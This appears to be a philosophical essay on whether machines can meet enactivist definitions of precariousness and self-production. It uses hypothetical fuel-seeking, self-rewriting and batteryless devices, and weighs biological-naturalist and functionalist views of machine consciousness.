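The concept of a Turing machine leaves open how durable the machine's parts are and where its power comes from. Engineers usually make the power supply independent of the calculations because users want reliable answers. A designer could instead build a mobile machine that runs on chemical fuel and calculates how to find more of it, so that its calculations depend on the fuel they help secure. Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude that this machine would have some degree of precariousness, "or something close to that".

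The claim about self-determination is true but too broad. It comes from the biologist Humberto Maturana, who thought it applied to every physical system. Even a marble table qualifies, because its structure determines that it does not respond to the touch of a finger.

A more serious problem is that the argument for closure shows only that the machine's parts influence one another, not that they need one another to continue, as Di Paolo's definition requires. Villalobos and Dewhurst draw this distinction themselves when they discuss precariousness. Changing a thermostat's target temperature alters how it regulates the room, while unplugging it stops the regulation. The loop through the tape only affects how the machine runs, since a head that could no longer write could still read symbols, move and change state, although its answers would be wrong.

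The search for fuel closes this gap, because the calculations do stop without energy. Whether the machine is also precarious depends on how one tests it. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, a process isn't precarious if outside support alone keeps it going once the network is gone. Suppose an engineer scrambles the search program and hands the machine fuel every hour. The processor keeps executing instructions, though useless ones, so the machine seems to fail the test. But the engineer has added support. A fairer test would be to scramble the program and leave the machine in the same field with the same fuel lying around. The machine would find none and stop, so it meets the precariousness condition, read literally.

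The argument therefore shows that Di Paolo's definition doesn't exclude computers. But meeting the definition wouldn't make a computer much more like an organism, because a machine that has run out of fuel is still intact. Villalobos and Dewhurst also leave aside the norms, purposes and individuality that enactivists associate with precariousness.

### An illustration: a program that must keep rewriting itself

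A designer could go further and make the program itself perishable. The example that follows is hypothetical, but it needs only familiar components.

The leaky capacitors in a laptop's memory normally come with a circuit that restores their charge. Suppose a designer leaves this circuit out and gives the job to the program:

```
repeat forever:
    for each word in memory, including the words of this loop:
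        read the word
        write it back at full charge
    do a little of the main task
```

In this memory, writing a word restores its charge but reading it doesn't. A stored 1 starts at a voltage *V₀*, which leaks away with a time constant *τ*, and the processor reads it as a 1 until the voltage falls to half. If *τ* is 100 milliseconds, a 1 lasts for

t = τ ln 2 ≈ 69 milliseconds

If the program takes 5 microseconds to rewrite a word, it can rewrite 1,000 words in 5 milliseconds. Each stored 1 loses about 5% of its voltage in that time before the loop restores it. If the main task runs only briefly in each round, the program can last as long as the hardware.

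Suppose an engineer changes one instruction so that the loop reads each word without writing it back. The power stays on, and the temperature and clock speed don't change. After about 69 milliseconds the 1s begin to turn into 0s, including those in the loop, and soon the whole program is lost. The stored pattern has run down because its organisation changed, which seems to be what Di Paolo's definition requires.

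The loop is also operationally closed. If it consists of ten words, each depends on the other nine to rewrite it and helps to rewrite them in turn. The 990 words of the main task depend on the loop but do nothing for it, so they are outside the network, like a bacterium's waste. There is also a limit that the designer didn't set directly. If one round of rewriting takes longer than 69 milliseconds, words fade before the loop gets back to them. The program and its data therefore can't be longer than

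0.0693 / 0.000005 ≈ 13,900 words

The program is a better candidate for precariousness than the ring of spiking neurons, which a single spike can restart after the ring falls silent. Once the program has faded, the instructions for rewriting it are gone too, so somebody has to load a new copy.

Di Paolo would probably make the same objection he made to Bittorio. The capacitors leak in the same way whether they hold a program or nonsense, and the processor follows the same rules whatever the instructions are, so the processes that matter don't depend on the stored pattern.

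A defender could reply that organisms also rely on things they don't produce. A bacterium depends on the laws of chemistry, which would still hold if every bacterium died. If such dependence disqualifies the program, it seems to disqualify the bacterium too.

The reply is right that every system depends on some background, but a processor, unlike a law of nature, is an arrangement of matter that somebody made and that can crack or overheat. The corresponding parts of a bacterium are its enzymes, ribosomes and membrane, which the bacterium makes itself.

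Some organisms blur this distinction. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* mentions *Carsonella*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of sap-sucking insects. It has only 182 genes and none for making membranes, and Godfrey-Smith suggests it is probably better thought of as part of the insect's cell. The program depends on outside help far more than *Carsonella* does, because it preserves only its own bits. The definition as written covers the stored pattern but not the machine that stores it.

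This program would do badly on a batteryless device. The small device with a 100-microfarad buffer stays off for almost four seconds at a time, so its first power failure would erase the program. To prevent that, the device would have to wake for 5 milliseconds in every 69. This would take an average of about 0.22 mW even if the device used no power while asleep, and it harvests only 0.1 mW. A panel three times the size might supply enough power, and rationing energy would then protect the program's existence as well as its running time.

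### Permissive and strict accounts

Some recent definitions of precariousness are weaker than Di Paolo's. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) defines "synthetic precariousness" for artificial agents that use language. An artefact is precarious in this sense if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. Those conditions must be able to fail, the artefact's actions must affect them, and changes in them must affect its later actions.

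Chen and Chen count some systems with only simulated bodies as precarious. One has four language-model agents whose power shrinks every turn. The agents can negotiate and transfer power to one another, and any agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently. Chen and Chen count a simulated robot with hunger, thirst and curiosity as only partly precarious, because it can carry on when these needs go unmet.

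Chen and Chen also built an agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When damage to its simulated body persisted, the agent's choice of words affected its own future. When the experimenters reset the body, the agent's words still influenced the partner but no longer affected the agent's survival. This is good evidence that lasting damage affects how the agent fares, although the damage, like the energy of the animals in *Creatures*, is only a number.

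A batteryless sensor that rations its energy seems to meet this definition. It regulates its capacity to keep running, that capacity can fail, transmitting uses it up, and a falling voltage changes what the sensor does next.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set a much stricter condition for living things, which he called closure to efficient causation. The efficient cause of a process is whatever carries it out, such as an enzyme that turns one chemical into another. In a closed system, the system itself produces all of these causes. Rosen expressed this with functions:

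- Metabolism *f* turns raw materials *a* into products *b*: f(a) = b.
- The parts that carry out metabolism wear out, so a repair process *Φ* uses the products to replace them: Φ(b) = f.
- The repair process also needs replacing, so a further process *β* produces it: β(f) = Φ.

This could go on forever, since *β* would need replacing too. Rosen's solution was that, under certain conditions, the products *b* can themselves act as *β*, which closes the chain into a loop. The condition is similar to closure of constraints. A batteryless sensor fails it at the second line because nothing in the sensor makes new circuits. The program that rewrites itself restores its own instructions, but nothing in the system replaces the processor that runs them.

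In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned enactive ideas into two principles for designing artificial agents. According to *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), the first is that designers should create conditions in which an agent can produce and sustain its own identity under precarious circumstances, and the second is that the agent should be adaptive. The fuel-seeking Turing machine might be adaptive, but it doesn't produce its own identity, because a designer builds and programs it.

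*The Problem of Meaning* acknowledges that engineers have found it difficult to build agents that physically produce themselves. It instead considers robots with "sensorimotor autonomy", whose patterns of behaviour sustain themselves as habits do. A habit of drinking coffee in the morning persists partly because each cup makes the next more likely, and it may fade if the person stops. A robot could have self-sustaining habits without a metabolism.

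But such a habit would be much like the self-rewriting program. It would depend on its own repetition, while the robot's body would last without it. People can also have habits that are bad for them, such as smoking, because their bodies have needs that a habit can work against. If a robot's only norms come from its habits, it is hard to see how a habit could be bad for the robot, except by interfering with another habit.

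The accounts classify the three machines as follows:

| Requirement | Sensor that rations energy | Fuel-seeking Turing machine | Self-rewriting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Paolo's definition, read literally | No | Yes | Yes, for the loop |
| Synthetic precariousness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rosen's closure | No | No | No |

The program lacks synthetic precariousness because it rewrites its memory at the same rate however faded the memory is. If it checked the voltages and rewrote its memory faster when they were low, it would probably qualify. Chen and Chen's definition concerns how a system responds to a threat, while Di Paolo's concerns what a system's processes need to continue, so the first is not simply a looser version of the second.

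### From precariousness to a point of view

Many enactivists think that precariousness gives an organism needs, and with them a point of view. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raise a problem for this claim. If events are good or bad for an organism, the organism must somehow evaluate them. If that evaluation is a physical change inside the organism, either something must evaluate the change in turn, and the explanation never ends, or a blind mechanism is enough, and it is unclear why there should be a mind at all.

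Some theorists accept that conclusion for simple organisms. Radical enactivists deny that such organisms deal in meanings, though they still think their behaviour is directed at things. Theorists who follow Maturana more closely think human observers read even this directedness into the behaviour. So not everyone in this tradition would agree that a precarious machine must have a mind. A separate argument is needed to settle whether it would be conscious, meaning that being in some of its states would feel like something.

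### Godfrey-Smith's case for metabolism

Godfrey-Smith argues that metabolism matters to experience, starting with the simplest organisms. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those it detected a few seconds earlier. It swims straight if conditions are improving and tumbles in a random direction if they are worsening. The AsTAR scheduling method makes a similar comparison when it checks whether a sensor's voltage is rising or falling, but the bacterium uses the result to maintain its own metabolism and boundary. Godfrey-Smith thinks this makes it a subject in a minimal sense, with a richer point of view than a digital camera, which also senses and computes.

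Godfrey-Smith doesn't conclude that bacteria feel anything, because he thinks experience requires being a minimal subject and also having a richer kind of sensing and action, which developed as animals evolved.

Godfrey-Smith argues that computers don't do the same things as brains, even if they perceive and learn in a broad sense. In a brain, small molecules such as nitric oxide spread between neurons, blood vessels and supporting cells, and affect how the connections between neurons change. Each use also changes a neuron, so it responds differently the next time it receives the same stimulus. Engineers try to prevent such changes in computer chips. Godfrey-Smith is therefore still a functionalist, meaning he thinks that what a system does determines its mental states, but he thinks the fine details of what it does matter.

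The philosopher David Chalmers argues against giving biology this role. He imagines a person whose brain has an electronic backup with exactly the same functional organisation, with control switching rapidly between the two. If only the brain produced normal experience, the person's experience would keep changing or disappearing while their behaviour stayed the same. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the backup would produce the same experience.

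Godfrey-Smith replies that no electronic backup could have exactly the same organisation as a living brain. Switching to it would change the internal processes and, at some level of detail, the behaviour, so Chalmers's puzzle wouldn't arise. This is a good reply to the assumption that an exact duplicate is possible, but it doesn't establish which details matter. Shifting one neuron's signal by a microsecond also changes the details, and few people would expect that to change what someone feels. Godfrey-Smith concludes only that there is no reason to think an ordinary computer would have experience like ours, which leaves open whether it might have some other kind.

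The fine details that Godfrey-Smith describes are also different from precariousness. A memristor changes with use, though nothing threatens its existence. The self-rewriting program is always at risk of disappearing, but it has no spreading chemicals, and its circuits don't change usefully as they work. Making a machine more fragile would therefore do little by itself to make it more like a brain.

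A machine with a metabolism might also have to be built at the scale of molecules. Inside a cell, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell gets its work done by steering the resulting motion. Godfrey-Smith thinks life could hardly have begun at the scale of familiar machines, though people might later build something different.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reject the starting point of even this fine-grained functionalism. They hold that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism, whereas a computation is a description that depends on how an observer divides a system into states. They leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness, so their view rules out consciousness in programs as such more firmly than in machines.

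### What Seth says about robots with needs

Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive, including those from inside the body, and its predictions about the body help to control it and keep it alive. This self-maintenance extends down to single cells. Neurons may sometimes fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up, in which case the same spike would both carry a signal and help to maintain the cell.

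Seth emphasizes autopoiesis, in which a system continually regenerates its own material parts and maintains a boundary around itself. Living cells do this, while computers and factories produce things other than themselves.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, quote Seth as conceding that robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis and allostasis". Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions within limits, and allostasis means doing so by adjusting before the need arises. According to the paper, Seth also accepts that this would make the robots "artificially alive" and give them "real artificial consciousness".

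Seth's article says that robots could need energy and structural upkeep, and that this could give them real homeostasis, but the same sentence excludes autopoiesis. In a different passage, Seth says that "real artificial consciousness" will be possible only if people create machines that are "in some relevant sense alive". Here, being alive is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and Seth states elsewhere that life can exist without consciousness. On Seth's view, therefore, regulating its energy doesn't make a robot conscious, or even alive.

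Solms and colleagues might reply that autopoiesis can be artificial too, and they cite work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston as proof. But that work was a computer simulation, and Seth argues that simulating a process generally doesn't reproduce it, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A computer that simulates a cell rebuilding its membrane doesn't rebuild its own parts.

Another objection, from Kleiner in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is that most of the properties in Seth's argument might not be unique to living things. Homeostasis is a clear example, since a batteryless sensor can regulate a real voltage. If such a property explained consciousness, being alive would not be what mattered. Seth could answer by relying on autopoiesis, which no present robot has, but could then rely less on prediction and regulation. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on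 the article, doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of, partly because people can combine evolved and engineered materials. Seth doesn't insist on carbon either, and says that the whole argument may be wrong.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks prediction is the wrong basis for it. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in its den for years, but it has to go out into much less predictable surroundings to mate. A coral releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and never finds out whether fertilization follows. Godfrey-Smith uses these examples to argue against the primacy of prediction, but they also count against explaining everything that matters to an animal by its need to stay alive, since the spider would be more likely to survive if it stayed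 in its den.

### The functionalist reply

Many functionalists deny that consciousness requires precariousness. Computational functionalists hold that running the right computation is enough, whether or not the computer is in any danger.

A thought experiment counts against the view that consciousness requires a real risk of running out of energy. Two robots gather their own energy, and neither ever runs out. They are identical except that one has a hidden backup battery, which never supplies any current. The robots go through exactly the same states throughout their lives. If consciousness required a real risk of running out, the unused battery could be the only reason that one robot felt something and the other didn't, which is hard to believe.

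This argument is strong against tying consciousness to energetic precarity, but much weaker against views based on self-production. A bacterium with a hidden store of sugar would still make enzymes, and on those views this present activity matters, rather than the risk of starving. To argue against them, a functionalist needs something like Chalmers's argument about replacing the brain.

People who deny that machines can be conscious can also accept that energy dependence proves little. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) point out that AI systems, like all physical systems, need energy and must get rid of waste to keep working, but they hold that only autopoietic life can be a conscious subject. Their argument rests on a form of idealism, the view that experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears. They accept that evidence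 alone can't settle whether to adopt idealism, so a functionalist who rejects it has little reason to accept their conclusion about machines.

Solms and colleagues hold a different functionalist position, that needs matter but can be simulated. Their agent balances three needs in a simple virtual world. It works out which need is most urgent and adjusts its plans according to its confidence that they will succeed. They argue that a feeling is a state that is good or bad for the system, differs in kind from other such states, and takes priority over them. An organism must distinguish severe overheating from a severe lack of air, for instance, because if it responded only to its total need, it could suffocate while cooling down.

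This explains well why an organism should keep its needs separate, but separate needs don't have to involve feelings. A batteryless sensor could track its voltage and free memory separately and deal with whichever was more urgent. Solms and colleagues require more, especially in how their agent handles uncertainty, but it isn't obvious why the extra calculation should produce a feeling. They acknowledge that the comparison with the brain depends on functionalist assumptions.

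### Scoring a batteryless sensor

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to assess machines without first choosing between these theories. It distinguishes five levels at which consciousness might depend on how a system is organised: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its environment. Assessors look for indicators at each level and combine the evidence with how plausible they find the theories at that level. The result is a probability, so failing an indicator counts against a system but doesn't rule consciousness out.

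The two organism-level features most relevant to assessing a batteryless sensor are existential precariousness and homeostatic regulation. The sensor does badly on the first, because a power failure stops it but leaves it intact. Rationing energy makes failures rarer but no more dangerous. A self-rewriting program would do somewhat better, because the program would cease to exist when it failed.

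How much homeostatic regulation a device has depends on its design. The waste-bin sensor has almost none, because it uses its energy on a single report and shuts down. A node that uses AsTAR has some, because it keeps its voltage near a target.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives four more demanding requirements for machines that regulate their internal states. The machine must estimate its own condition, keep it within limits, adjust to uncertainty, and change its goals when its condition changes. The AsTAR node meets the first two while there is enough light. It doesn't track uncertainty, and its goal is always to transmit, though it changes how often it does so. Candia-Rivera also suggests how a learning machine could include its condition in its reward:

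r = r_task − λc

Here *r_task* is the reward for doing the task, *c* is a penalty that grows as internal variables leave their preferred ranges, and *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. A designer could add this penalty to a batteryless sensor, but would still choose the ranges and *λ*. Candia-Rivera calls such signals computational proxies and says that artificial systems have no existential concern.

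Better regulation would probably change the sensor's overall probability very little. In a simplified version of the calculation, which ignores the links between levels, the probability is a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

Each *w* is the weight someone gives to a level, and each *p* is the probability that the system has what consciousness requires at that level. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the organismic level a weight of 0.2, and that evidence of homeostasis raises *p₄* from 1% to 5%. The total rises by 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

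The choice of weights can matter much more. Chandaria and colleagues obtained figures for current large language models from below 0.01 to about 0.8 by varying the weights and the readings of the evidence. They present this spread as a sign of how sensitive the method is, not as a range for the true probability. Putting all the weight on the organismic level would give the sensor's homeostasis five times as much influence as in the example, but it would also give full weight to the sensor's lack of existential precariousness.
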